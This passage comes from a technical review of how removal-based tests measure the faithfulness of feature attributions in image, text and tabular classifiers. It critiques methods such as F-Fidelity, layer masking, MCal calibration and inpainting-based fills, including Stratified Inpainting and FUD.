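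$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\right).$$

They set $\alpha$ at one half and average over 50 random draws.

In an image of 1,000 pixels with 400 in the explanation, removing half of the explanation would remove 200 pixels, twice the most removed from any input during fine-tuning. The cap lowers this to 100. Removing half of the other 600 pixels would remove 300, which the cap also lowers to 100. Without the cap, the copy would again receive unfamiliar inputs whenever the explanation was large or, for $\text{Fid}^-$, whenever it was small.

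The cap matches the number of missing pixels to fine-tuning, but not their arrangement. If the explanation is a heron's head of 100 pixels, the test removes 50 of them and leaves the rest of the picture intact. Fine-tuning removed at most a tenth of the pixels, scattered across the whole picture, so a region with half its pixels missing is still unusual. Partial removal is also a weak intervention, because a head with every second pixel gone is still recognisable, and a model trained to tolerate scattered gaps may hardly react.

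The cap also helps a user estimate how many features an explanation should contain, provided the ranking is already good. Suppose an attribution ranks all of an object's pixels above the background, and the object fills 25% of the image. As the explanation size $s$ grows from zero, the test removes more of the object and $\text{Fid}^+$ rises. The cap takes effect at 20%. Between 20% and 25%, the test removes a constant number of object pixels, so the score stays level. Beyond 25%, background pixels enter the draw, fewer of the removed pixels belong to the object, and the score falls. The plateau therefore ends at the size of the object. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised attributions and found the plateau on coloured handwritten digits, though its corners were less sharp.

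### Attributions spoiled on purpose

Nobody knows the true ranking of two real attribution methods, so Zheng and colleagues created attributions with a known ranking by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into one attribution. Most experiments used 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% noise. More noise should make an attribution less faithful, so a sound test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. They ran each test at explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the input, took the area under the resulting curve, and correlated the test's ranking with the true one.

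| Data and attribution | Plain fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activity sensors, recurrent network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
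| Activity sensors, convolutional network | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler faults, recurrent network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 1.00 | not reported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 0.94 | not reported | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Rank correlation with the true order when the test removes top-ranked features, from Zheng and colleagues, with signs reversed so that 1 is perfect. The image rows use a ResNet, and the sensor, boiler and review rows use integrated gradients.*

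With only six versions, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.94, so small differences mean nothing. The negative entries are serious because they show that on CIFAR-100, plain fidelity and ROAR both gave noisier versions of Grad-CAM higher faithfulness scores. For plain fidelity, the likely reason is that noise breaks up Grad-CAM's compact regions into scattered pixels, and scattered black pixels disturb an ordinary network badly. With a random 10% of pixels removed, the original network's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81%, while the fine-tuned copy still reached 72.97%. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to class information leakage and possible trouble with training, but they did not test which was responsible.

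All four tests ordered the image attributions perfectly when they kept the top-ranked features and removed others. On the boiler data this was the harder direction, and F-Fidelity reached 0.86, against 0.53 for R-Fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.22 for plain fidelity.

R-Fidelity, which queries the original model, was already perfect in eight of the table's nine rows, so partial removal rather than fine-tuning must account for most of the improvement there. Where F-Fidelity does improve on R-Fidelity, it adds both the fine-tuned copy and the cap, so the table can't separate their effects. The ablation study compares, from worst to best performance, plain fidelity, plain fidelity on the fine-tuned copy, and full F-Fidelity. It omits capped partial removal on the original model, the most interesting case for an auditor.

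The degraded attributions are also easy to rank. Adding a fifth of noise is crude damage, whereas real methods may differ in which of two plausible regions they rank higher. The noise changes the shape of the masks as well as their faithfulness, so a test could produce the right order just by measuring how scattered the masks are.

On the film reviews, plain fidelity did about as well as the elaborate tests. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of language models, and advise removing random features to see how far accuracy falls before choosing a test. That is sensible for a particular model, but the results don't support a rule for text in general. Their recurrent network lost 2.6 points of accuracy when a tenth of the words were removed, but their transformer lost 7.6. Both models were small, and the larger language model that Hase and colleagues tested did much better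 on masked text after Counterfactual Training.

F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds to score two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 7,378 for ROAR. Fine-tuning took 2,925 of F-Fidelity's 4,026 seconds. Each further method would add about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and about 3,600 with ROAR. With 10 random draws instead of 50, scoring one method took about 180 seconds.

### Whether the copy relies on the same features

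Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, state the main objection to every surrogate, which is that what holds for the retrained model might not hold for the original. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* raises the same objection. Fine-tuning a copy ought to change the model less than training from scratch, but in the timing experiment F-Fidelity fine-tuned its copy for 100 epochs, which took as long as ROAR took to train a network from random weights.

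Zheng and colleagues reply that random masks favour no class, so fine-tuning on them should smooth the model's behaviour around each input without moving the broad boundaries between classes. As evidence, they report that the copy's accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images was 73.10%, against 73.23% for the original. The two models' predictions also agreed well on intact images, though less so after fine-tuning with a larger $\beta$. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two models highlighted similar regions, judged by eye on a few pictures.

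Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a fine-tuned copy works like the original model. Two models that are each wrong on 27% of images could disagree on 54% of them. Fine-tuning also sometimes changed accuracy on intact images. A vision transformer lost 3.3 points, and a convolutional network for boiler faults gained 4.2. Agreement between the two models' predictions is stronger evidence, but still inconclusive. If a stamp on an X-ray and the state of the lungs nearly always indicate the same diagnosis, a model that uses the stamp and one that uses the lungs will agree on nearly every intact image.

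The copy and the original model would give different outputs on images without the stamp. But if an experimenter makes those images by masking, she has to rely on the same outputs of the original that she distrusted, and a disagreement could mean either that the copy relies on something else or that the mask distorted the original's output. Natural examples, such as X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use stamps, would avoid this problem. An auditor would learn more about a surrogate from a few hundred of them than from its accuracy.

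An experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that differences between the explained model and the scoring model can affect the score. They tested explanations made with LIME, a method that removes random regions of an image many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. When they scored on a vision transformer, explanations of that same model did best, and explanations of a twin, identical except for its random seed, came second. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so it should be closer to the original than a twin is, but Zheng and colleagues don't compare the two.

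### Why masked photographs become crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues mainly study how an ordinary network handles masked images. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out half of the patches at random, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this missingness bias. Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so the network was classifying the mask. When a quarter of the image was removed, most of the predictions that changed were unrelated to the original ones.

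Because of this bias, a removal test on the ResNet could not distinguish LIME explanations of the network itself from those of a twin network, those of a different architecture, or a random ranking. All four changed the predictions equally fast. After the network had trained with half of the patches blacked out, its own explanations changed the predictions fastest, as they should. This supports training on masks, although the model being scored is again different from the original.

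With a vision transformer, an experimenter can remove parts of an image without filling them in or training the model further. The model cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token that also records the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can drop the tokens of the removed patches and pass on the rest. When Jain and colleagues did this, the model's predictions stayed spread over the classes and often didn't change even when large parts of the image were removed. If a region didn't fit the patch grid, they dropped every patch it touched, so the test removed slightly more than the region itself.

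These inputs are less obviously in-distribution, since the transformer trained only on complete sets of patches. Jain and colleagues address this by retraining it with half of the tokens dropped. The retrained transformer changed its predictions about as often as the original when patches were removed, whereas the retrained and original ResNets differed widely. Since training on partial images made so little difference to the transformer, the original's outputs on them are probably sound. The architecture partly explains this robustness, because the transformer also showed less bias than the ResNet when both received black patches.

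Dropping patches doesn't hide the shape of the mask, because the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal which ones are missing. This is less of a risk than in ROAR, because the network had no chance to learn which mask shapes go with which class.

### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole image, so it can't skip a patch. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* imitates skipping with layer masking, which applies the mask at every layer. It first pads the edge of the masked region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, as far in as the filter reaches. It then applies the filter and passes on an updated mask, which marks a position as visible if the filter touched any visible value there. Near the end, where the network averages over all positions, layer masking divides by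 the visible share so that masking half the image doesn't halve the result.

Layer masking pads the edge of the masked region to prevent a sharp boundary that the network would process as part of the image. The padding is only as wide as the next filter requires, whereas an ordinary fill covers the whole region. Layer masking discards everything further inside.

| Masking method | Random patches | Most salient first | Least salient first |
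|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

*Area under the accuracy curve for a ResNet-50 as patches disappear, from Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks. Saliency here comes from maps supplied with the images.*

With black or grey patches, removing regions at random did more damage than removing the most important ones first, so the damage did not reflect how much evidence was removed. Important regions tend to be contiguous, and scattered squares look more like a crossword than one large hole does. With layer masking, removing the most important regions first did more damage than random removal, as expected. Layer masking also kept accuracy above 70% with half of the patches removed.

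To test how much the network used a mask's outline, the paper covered objects exactly, then cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. This destroys the outline but keeps the covered area the same. Of the masking methods compared, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the scrambled one, so it let the network gain the least from the shape. A mask's colour also misled the network, which often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when its body was blacked out.

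Training a surrogate on a fill doesn't teach it to ignore the shape of the filled area. In the same experiment, a ResNet-50 whose training included grey patches generally handled grey well, but for a few classes, including sunglasses, it still used the outline of the grey area.

Layer masking and dropping patches have an advantage over any fine-tuned copy because both compute exactly what the original network computes when nothing is masked. But they require access to the network's inner layers, so an auditor who can only send inputs and receive scores needs another method.

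### Correcting the output with MCal

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's scores after it produces them. Their example is a transformer that classifies brain scans as "no tumour" or one of three tumour types. As black patches cover more of the scan, the model's predictions shift towards "no tumour", even when the patches avoid the central area where tumours usually lie. If the shift is that regular, a simple correction might reverse it.

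They measure the drift as earlier work did, by comparing how often the model predicts each class. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that it assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ the share of masked ones, the bias is

$$\sum_c p'_c \ln \frac{p'_c}{p_c}.$$

This is 0.37 for a model that classifies 50% of the intact scans and 90% of the masked scans as healthy. It is zero if masking doesn't change the shares.

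Their method, MCal, takes the vector $z'$ of raw class scores (logits) for a masked input and replaces it with $Wz' + b$. For the brain scans, $W$ is a four-by-four table and $b$ a list of four numbers, 20 in all. MCal chooses them to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \operatorname{softmax}(Wz' + b)_{\hat{y}}\right],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the model predicted for the same input before masking. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. In a timing experiment, every fit finished within five seconds. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, because the drift grows with the number of missing features.

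Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical data sets: three of images with a vision transformer, two of exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and three tables with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. MCal reduced the bias to 0.00002 on one of the tables, while retraining on masked inputs left between 0.0056 and 0.0066 on the three. On one of the image sets, MCal reduced the bias to 0.0088. Retraining left 0.0007 on the brain scans, and 0.027 and 0.022 on the other two image sets. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial, confined to the output layer, and can be corrected without much computation.

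MCal had an advantage in the comparison with retraining because it used a separate correction for each masking rate, while retraining produced one model for all rates. With a single correction, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

The measure has a larger fault, because it depends only on how many predictions fall in each class. A model that ignored the masked scans and guessed at random, in the right proportions, would score a perfect zero. A low score therefore shows that the drift towards one class is gone, but not whether the corrected outputs follow the remaining evidence. The accuracy curves are more reassuring on that point, since correction didn't lower accuracy on masked inputs.

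### Whether the correction hides lost evidence

MCal learns to reproduce the answer the model gave before masking. A removal test relies on the answer changing when the evidence is removed, so the two aims seem to conflict.

MCal can hide a loss of information only up to a point, because its only input is the logits. If masking made the logits identical for all scans, the best correction would output the overall share of each class for every patient, which is the right answer when the logits carry no information about the individual scan. In the ideal case, MCal outputs the probability of the original prediction given the logits after masking.

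But MCal fits its correction on random masks. In an invented example, a model predicts tumours in 60% of intact scans, but classifies 90% of the same scans as healthy when half of the patches are black. MCal learns to shift all outputs at this masking rate towards "tumour", which is justified under random masks because most tumours remain partly visible. Now suppose an attribution correctly identifies the patches that contain a tumour, and the removal test covers them all. The uncorrected model's confidence in "tumour" falls from 0.95 to 0.10, while the corrected figure might be 0.50. Some of the difference is bias that should be removed, but some is real loss of evidence, and a correction that depends only on the logits and the masking rate can't separate them.

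The evidence that MCal improves explanations doesn't resolve this. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP (a method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others) got better sufficiency scores with the corrected model. But sufficiency improves whenever the model keeps its original prediction with features missing, and MCal trains it to do that, so a random ranking should benefit too. Only a wider margin over random would show that the attributions had become more faithful. Sridhar and colleagues also report that removing the top-ranked features lowered the corrected model's confidence less, which they count as robustness, though in a comprehensiveness test the same result counts against the attribution.

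If the lender's model outputs a single score for each applicant, $W$ and $b$ are a slope and an offset. As long as the slope is positive, MCal can change how large a drop in the score looks. But when two attributions remove the same number of features from one application, MCal cannot change which of them lowers the score more.

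## Filling removed image regions with generated content

A generative model can fill a removed image region with content that fits its surroundings, which is called inpainting. This makes the perturbed image look more like the tested model's training photographs. The tested model doesn't have to change, so an auditor who can only send it images and receive scores can still use this method.

### Averaging over plausible fills

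With a generator $G$, the experimenter can approximate the average $v(S)$ defined earlier, the model's expected output over all natural completions of the features that stay. She removes a region, draws $K$ fills from the generator's distribution $p_G$ given the remaining pixels $x_S$, and averages the model's outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p(\cdot \mid x_S)}\left[f(x_S, \hat{x})\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, \hat{x}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(k)} \sim p_G(\cdot \mid x_S).$$

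In an invented example, an experimenter removes a heron's beak from an image and generates four fills for the gap. Three contain a long beak, and the model's confidence in "heron" is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The fourth contains a duck's bill, and confidence is 0.10. The average is 0.70, but a test with a single fill could give any of the four values. None of the removal tests described below reports an average over several fills of the same gap.

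### The first generated fills

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses the formula in an attribution method called FIDO. The method searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when a generator fills in the rest of the image. The search takes about a minute per image on one GPU.

Chang and colleagues also ran a removal test with generated fills on 1,533 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet classified correctly. They removed pixels in the order each attribution gave and filled the gaps with CA-GAN, a pretrained inpainting network. They measured confidence as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and counted how many pixels they had to replace to produce a given share of the drop in confidence caused by replacing the whole image. FIDO needed the fewest pixels when it had also used CA-GAN to compute its attributions.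 Chang and colleagues concede that this version may have an advantage in a test that uses the same generator. Two other versions, one using a different neural generator and one using local averages, also beat those using a constant colour, blur or noise. That reduces the concern about circularity, but the experiment doesn't show that generated fills made the test more accurate.

In another experiment, they removed random pixels from 1,000 images and judged each fill by how much it restored the probability of the correct class. The two neural generators did best. This measure is sensible for random pixels because removing them rarely removes the whole object. But when the removed pixels are the evidence for the class, a fill that restores the prediction masks the effect the test is meant to measure.

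Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added the same inpainting network to three existing attribution methods. One method slides a grey patch across the image and records how much the class probability changes. Large grey patches outside the object's bounding box still changed the probability by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for inpainted patches. In LIME, which greys out random regions, the classifier labelled about a fifth of the perturbed images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a fungus). With inpainted regions, its labels were spread almost evenly across classes.

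The inpainted versions also did better on the deletion test, where LIME's area under the curve fell from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet (lower is better). But this test still set removed pixels to zero, so Agarwal and Nguyen scored the attributions on unfamiliar inputs even though they had used generated fills to compute them.

To test how well inpainting removes evidence, they cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways. A classifier that recognised 92.3% of the intact birds was right on 26.4% of the images when the holes were filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. They conclude that inpainting removes evidence more effectively than blur or grey. Low accuracy alone can't prove this, because noise lowered accuracy further while leaving the bird's outline visible. The noise may have disturbed the network more.

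The inpainting network failed at the reverse task, keeping the bird and replacing the background. It added feathers and beaks to the scenery, although Chang and colleagues had suggested that backgrounds might be easier to generate than objects. This matters for removal tests in LeRF order, which often leave the object in place. The added feathers are extra evidence for "bird", so they can keep the score high however much the test removes.

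### A generator can put the evidence back

Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their heads alone and is 0.92 confident that a photograph shows a dog. A faithful attribution ranks the head highest, so the experimenter removes the head. Because the body remains, the generator fills the gap with a new dog's head. Confidence falls only to about 0.90, and this drop of 0.02 suggests that the classifier hardly used the head. An unfaithful attribution that ranks the body highest gets almost the same score, because the classifier doesn't use the body and replacing it leaves confidence at 0.92.

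A better generator wouldn't help. Nearly every natural photograph with that body also has a dog's head, so the true $v(S)$ is near 0.90 too. The formula measures how much the removed region adds to what the rest of the image implies about the model's output. This contribution can be very small even when the model depends completely on the region.

The opposite error occurs when the test keeps only the features an attribution marks as important. If an attribution marks only the body, the generator fills in the head and confidence again reaches 0.90. The body then looks almost sufficient for the prediction, although the classifier never uses it. This happens because the generator has learned which features occur together and restores the missing one. A similar error arises in ROAR because the retrained network learns to use the remaining features.

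In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) observed this restoration in real images when they ran LIME with LaMa, a fast inpainting network, to fill the removed regions. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but missed a few pixels along their edges. LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from these remnants, and the result closely resembled the original image. Widening the mask by 8 pixels made LaMa paint background instead. In other examples, the same widening made the classifier's confidence drop sharply.

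Widening the mask hides remnants at the edge, but it can't fix the problem in the dog example unless the mask covers the whole dog. It also removes neighbouring content that the attribution didn't mark. On a separate measure of explanation quality, Lindl and colleagues got the best average by widening the mask by 3 pixels, and widening it by 8 did slightly worse than not widening it.

Measures of realism don't detect when a fill puts the removed object back, and can even give it a better score. Lindl and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activity on two sets of images and is low when the sets look alike. LaMa's fills scored 6.7, against 30.5 for filling each region with its average colour. The perturbed images came from the same photographs as the reference set, so putting every removed object back would have produced an excellent score.

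The evaluator must also choose which generator to use. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four inpainting models for explaining a seal detector. LaMa and the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and the researchers chose Stable Diffusion after inspecting the images by eye. LaMa's good results on ImageNet may therefore not hold for other kinds of images.

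Generated fills also make successive steps of a removal test harder to compare. A grey patch stays the same when the experimenter removes a second region, but a generator may repaint the first region differently. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is one reason inpainting made LIME's rankings less consistent between runs. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, ordinary LIME scored 0.889, LIME with LaMa inpainting scored 0.852, and LIME with the older inpainting network used by Agarwal and Nguyen scored 0.723. Agarwal and Nguyen had found that inpainting made LIME more consistent, but they compared whole heatmaps, while Lindl and colleagues compared the ten most important regions.

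### Painting the classifier's second choice

A text prompt can keep the generator from replacing a removed dog's head with another dog's head. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to fill the masked region, with the name of the class that the classifier ranked second on the original image as the prompt. If "dog" ranked first and "wolf" second, Stable Diffusion should replace the dog's head with a wolf's.

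The method, Stratified Inpainting, first averages the attribution over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because Stable Diffusion fills isolated pixels poorly. It then masks the top-ranked 10% of patches, fills them and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this for larger shares, up to 50%. At each share, an image scores zero unless the classifier's new top prediction is the class in the prompt, so a change to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", earns the attribution no credit.

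A successful change scores between 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the repainted region, $T$ the top-ranked region for the second class in the original image, and $T'$ the top-ranked region for that class in the new image. The score is

$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|}.$$

In an invented example, $T'$ contains 20 patches. Twelve lie in the repainted region, and another three were already in $T$, so $w$ is 15/20, or 0.75. The idea is that the evidence for "wolf" should be either in the repainted region or where the attribution had already placed it. The final score at each share is the average over all images.

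The 50% limit exists because, with more of the image to fill, Stable Diffusion often produces the second class by adding another object. This can also happen with smaller gaps. If an attribution wrongly marks a large patch of sky, Stable Diffusion may paint a wolf there, and the classifier may predict "wolf" even though the sky had nothing to do with "dog". The weight doesn't correct for this, because the new wolf lies inside $M$ and counts as a success. The prompt therefore prevents the generator from restoring the old evidence, but the prediction may change only because of the new evidence it adds.

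The method also requires classes that Stable Diffusion can generate and the classifier can recognise. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 images for every ImageNet class and kept the classes in which the classifier recognised at least half the images. That left 661 of the 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for a vision transformer. The test uses only images whose second-ranked class is on this list, so it leaves out many fine-grained categories, such as similar breeds or species, where an explanation might be most useful.

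They compared inpainting with three ordinary fills on four classifiers, measuring how far real attribution methods scored from a random ranking.

| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stratified Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

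*Average distance between attribution methods and a random ranking (higher is better), from Cohen and colleagues. AlexNet distinguished only cats from dogs.*

On the three convolutional networks, inpainting separated the methods from the random baseline more clearly than the other fills did, though its lead over blur on ResNet-50 was small. Blur did slightly better on the vision transformer. Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the distances, so the table doesn't show whether the original differences were large compared with the noise.

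The weight $w$ probably accounts for part of the lead. If the random ranking changes each time, a share $p$ of the patches in $T'$ lies in $M$ by chance, and the same share lies in $T$. The expected weight is then $1-(1-p)^2$, which is 0.19 when $p$ is 10% and 0.75 when it is 50%. A useless attribution that always marks the centre of the image gets a weight of 1, because $T'$ and $M$ are the same region. The weight therefore lowers a random ranking's score for inconsistency, even when its repainted patches changed the prediction just as often. Cohen and colleagues report that the methods' scores are closer together without the weight, but they don't give the unweighted distance from random.

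The shape of the masks may also affect the result. With ordinary fills, SmoothGrad came first on the convolutional networks, while inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered heatmaps benefited from unfamiliar inputs. But a compact masked region also gives Stable Diffusion more room to paint a recognisable object, which helps Grad-CAM. A random ranking that marks one compact region would help separate the two effects.

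They also ran a user study, showing 22 participants heatmaps from cases where inpainting and an ordinary fill favoured different attribution methods. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the heatmap that inpainting had favoured. This is evidence only of plausibility, since the participants couldn't see what the classifier relied on, though Cohen and colleagues also count it as evidence of faithfulness.

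### Repainting away from the predicted class

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* that earlier generative fills can add evidence for the predicted class, because the generator receives no information about the classifier. Their method, FUD, uses the classifier's gradient to steer the fill away from that class without specifying a replacement class.

FUD uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through many small steps. At each step, the model estimates $\nabla_x \log P(x)$, the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more like its training images. FUD starts with noise in the removed region and the original pixels elsewhere. Its update can be written as

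$$x^{t-1} = x^t + c\left[s_\theta(x^t) - g_t\,\nabla_{x^t} \log P(y \mid x^t)\right] + \sqrt{2c}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $t$ counts the steps left, $c$ is the step size, $s_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. The gradient of $\log P(y \mid x^t)$ shows how to raise the classifier's confidence in the predicted class $y$, so subtracting it lowers that confidence. The switch $g_t$ is 0 at first and 1 later. After each step, FUD puts the original pixels back wherever the test is supposed to keep them:

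$$x^{t-1} \leftarrow (1-M) \odot x + M \odot x^{t-1},$$

where the mask $M$ is one for removed pixels and zero for the others.

The switch for the classifier term starts at zero because the early images are mostly noise, so the classifier's gradient on them carries little information. In the experiment that tests this schedule, Zhu and colleagues turn the term on for the last 50 of 1,000 steps.

FUD removes features in least-relevant-first (LeRF) order and records the classifier's confidence on the repainted images. An attribution scores better the longer confidence stays high. Zhu and colleagues don't test the opposite order, partly because keeping only unimportant features often leaves an uninformative image, such as a few patches of grass. They add that the classifier term would tend to amplify adversarial effects in that case.

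Evaluating one attribution of one image took 4.04 seconds with 100 steps of a faster sampler and 0.40 seconds with 10 steps. With 100 steps, evaluating eleven attribution methods on 1,000 images would take about 12 hours per classifier. These timings are supposed to include every removal level, but the main text gives a few seconds for each level, which would make the total several times longer. FUD needs no new training if a suitable diffusion model already exists.

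### What the classifier term changes

The classifier term addresses the restored dog's head directly, but it also changes what the test measures. If the term were active throughout, at the strength in the formula, the ideal sampler would draw each completion with probability proportional to $P(x)/P(y \mid x)$. The average confidence over these completions would be

$$\frac{\int P(x)\,dx}{\int P(x)/P(y \mid x)\,dx} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[1/P(y \mid x)\right]},$$

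where the integrals run over completions of the kept pixels, and the expectation uses their natural frequencies. This is the harmonic mean of the classifier's confidence, whereas $v(S)$ is the ordinary mean.

Suppose that 99 of 100 natural completions give the dog a head, and the classifier's confidence on each is 0.90. The other completion hides the head behind a bush, and the confidence is 0.01. The ordinary mean is 0.89, but the harmonic mean is $1/(0.99/0.90 + 0.01/0.01)$, or about 0.48, so one rare fill nearly halves the score. The lower score helps to reveal that the head mattered, but it no longer describes the classifier's typical output on natural images.

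In practice the classifier term is active only near the end of generation, which creates another problem. Zhu and colleagues say that by then the image is close to a natural photograph but features of the original class haven't yet appeared. It's hard to see how both can be true of the dog. A diffusion model normally settles the main shapes early and uses the last steps for fine detail, so a nearly finished image usually already shows whether the dog has a head. If the head is already there, the classifier term is more likely to alter its pixels slightly than to replace it with a bush.

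A standard way to make adversarial examples, images that fool a network but look unchanged to people, is to make small changes that follow the classifier's gradient and lower its confidence. FUD may therefore lower confidence without removing the evidence it was meant to remove. Chang and colleagues had met a similar problem when FIDO searched for regions whose removal lowered the class score. They noted that there are many ways to raise the probability of one of the other 999 ImageNet classes, and that adversarial examples exploit this.

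The experiment on the timing of the switch can't rule out adversarial changes. Zhu and colleagues measured how well the classifier's confidence tracked the share of features kept. The relation stayed flat until the classifier term was switched on, then strengthened sharply. Removing real evidence would produce that pattern, but so would adversarial changes, which can alter more pixels when more are missing. Running the same images through a second network would help distinguish these explanations. Removing a dog's head should lower both networks' confidence, whereas an adversarial change should mostly affect the network whose gradient produced it.

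The paper is also inconsistent about which network supplies the gradient. According to the method section, it is the classifier being evaluated, but the configuration section specifies a separate pretrained classifier.

If the gradient comes from the evaluated classifier, FUD tailors each fill to weaken that classifier's prediction. Two classifiers then receive different images, and a classifier that is easily fooled gets lower scores for the same quality of attribution. Taking the gradient from a separate classifier would reduce this problem, but that classifier may rely on different features. If the evaluated model recognises cows by the grass and the separate one recognises them by their shape, the gradient would do little to stop FUD from painting new grass.

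The printed algorithm adds to the uncertainty because it reverses what the text describes, applying the classifier term while the image is still noisy and turning it off near the end. These may be errors in the write-up rather than in the experiments, but anyone reproducing the scores will have to check the code.

### Similar images and smooth curves

Zhu and colleagues used an out-of-distribution detector to measure how unusual the perturbed images were for the original classifier. They report its AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen perturbed image as more unusual than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. They also measured how similar the perturbed images were to the originals, using measures such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when pixel values differ less. An appendix compares FUD with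 other remedies, including ROAD's noisy linear imputation, the single-deletion test of Hesse and colleagues, and a protocol by Gevaert and colleagues.

| Test | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, vision transformer | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 | 10.5 |
| Single deletion | 0.802 | 0.833 | 10.6 |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.668 | 23.8 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 | 18.2 |
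| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 | 25.2 |

*How easily a detector recognises perturbed images (0.5 is best) and how closely they match the originals (higher means more similar), from Zhu and colleagues.*

FUD's images are clearly closer to in-distribution than zero-filled images, though the detector still detects many of them. FUD's advantage over the closest competitor is small, at 0.026 over ROAD on ResNet-50 and 0.023 over Gevaert and colleagues' protocol on the vision transformer. On ResNet-50, ROAD achieves most of the improvement over zero fill without a diffusion model.

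The comparison with the single-deletion test is unfair because Zhu and colleagues evaluate its images with the original classifier instead of the fine-tuned one the test uses. This fits their aim of scoring the original model, but the 0.802 doesn't show that the single-deletion test fails in its intended use.

The detector can also rate an image as more typical because the fill restored the removed evidence. It uses the classifier's raw class scores and flags images with low scores as unusual. If the fill paints the dog's head back in, the score for "dog" stays high and the detector doesn't flag the image.

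PSNR shows this fault most plainly, because a perfect value requires restoring every removed pixel exactly. Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's images are almost indistinguishable from the originals when at least half of the features remain. When half of the pixels were removed using integrated gradients' rankings, the PSNR was 34.0. If all the error lies in the removed half, those pixels differ from the originals by about 3% of the brightness range. Integrated gradients tends to select scattered pixels, and the diffusion model can restore most of what lies between them.

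Scattered pixels may preserve the prediction because they let the generator reconstruct the whole picture, rather than because the classifier relied on them. This is a serious problem for a test that gives high scores to attributions whose kept pixels preserve the prediction. The four highest-scoring attribution methods under FUD all add up gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. They may be more faithful than the rest, or their masks may be easier to fill.

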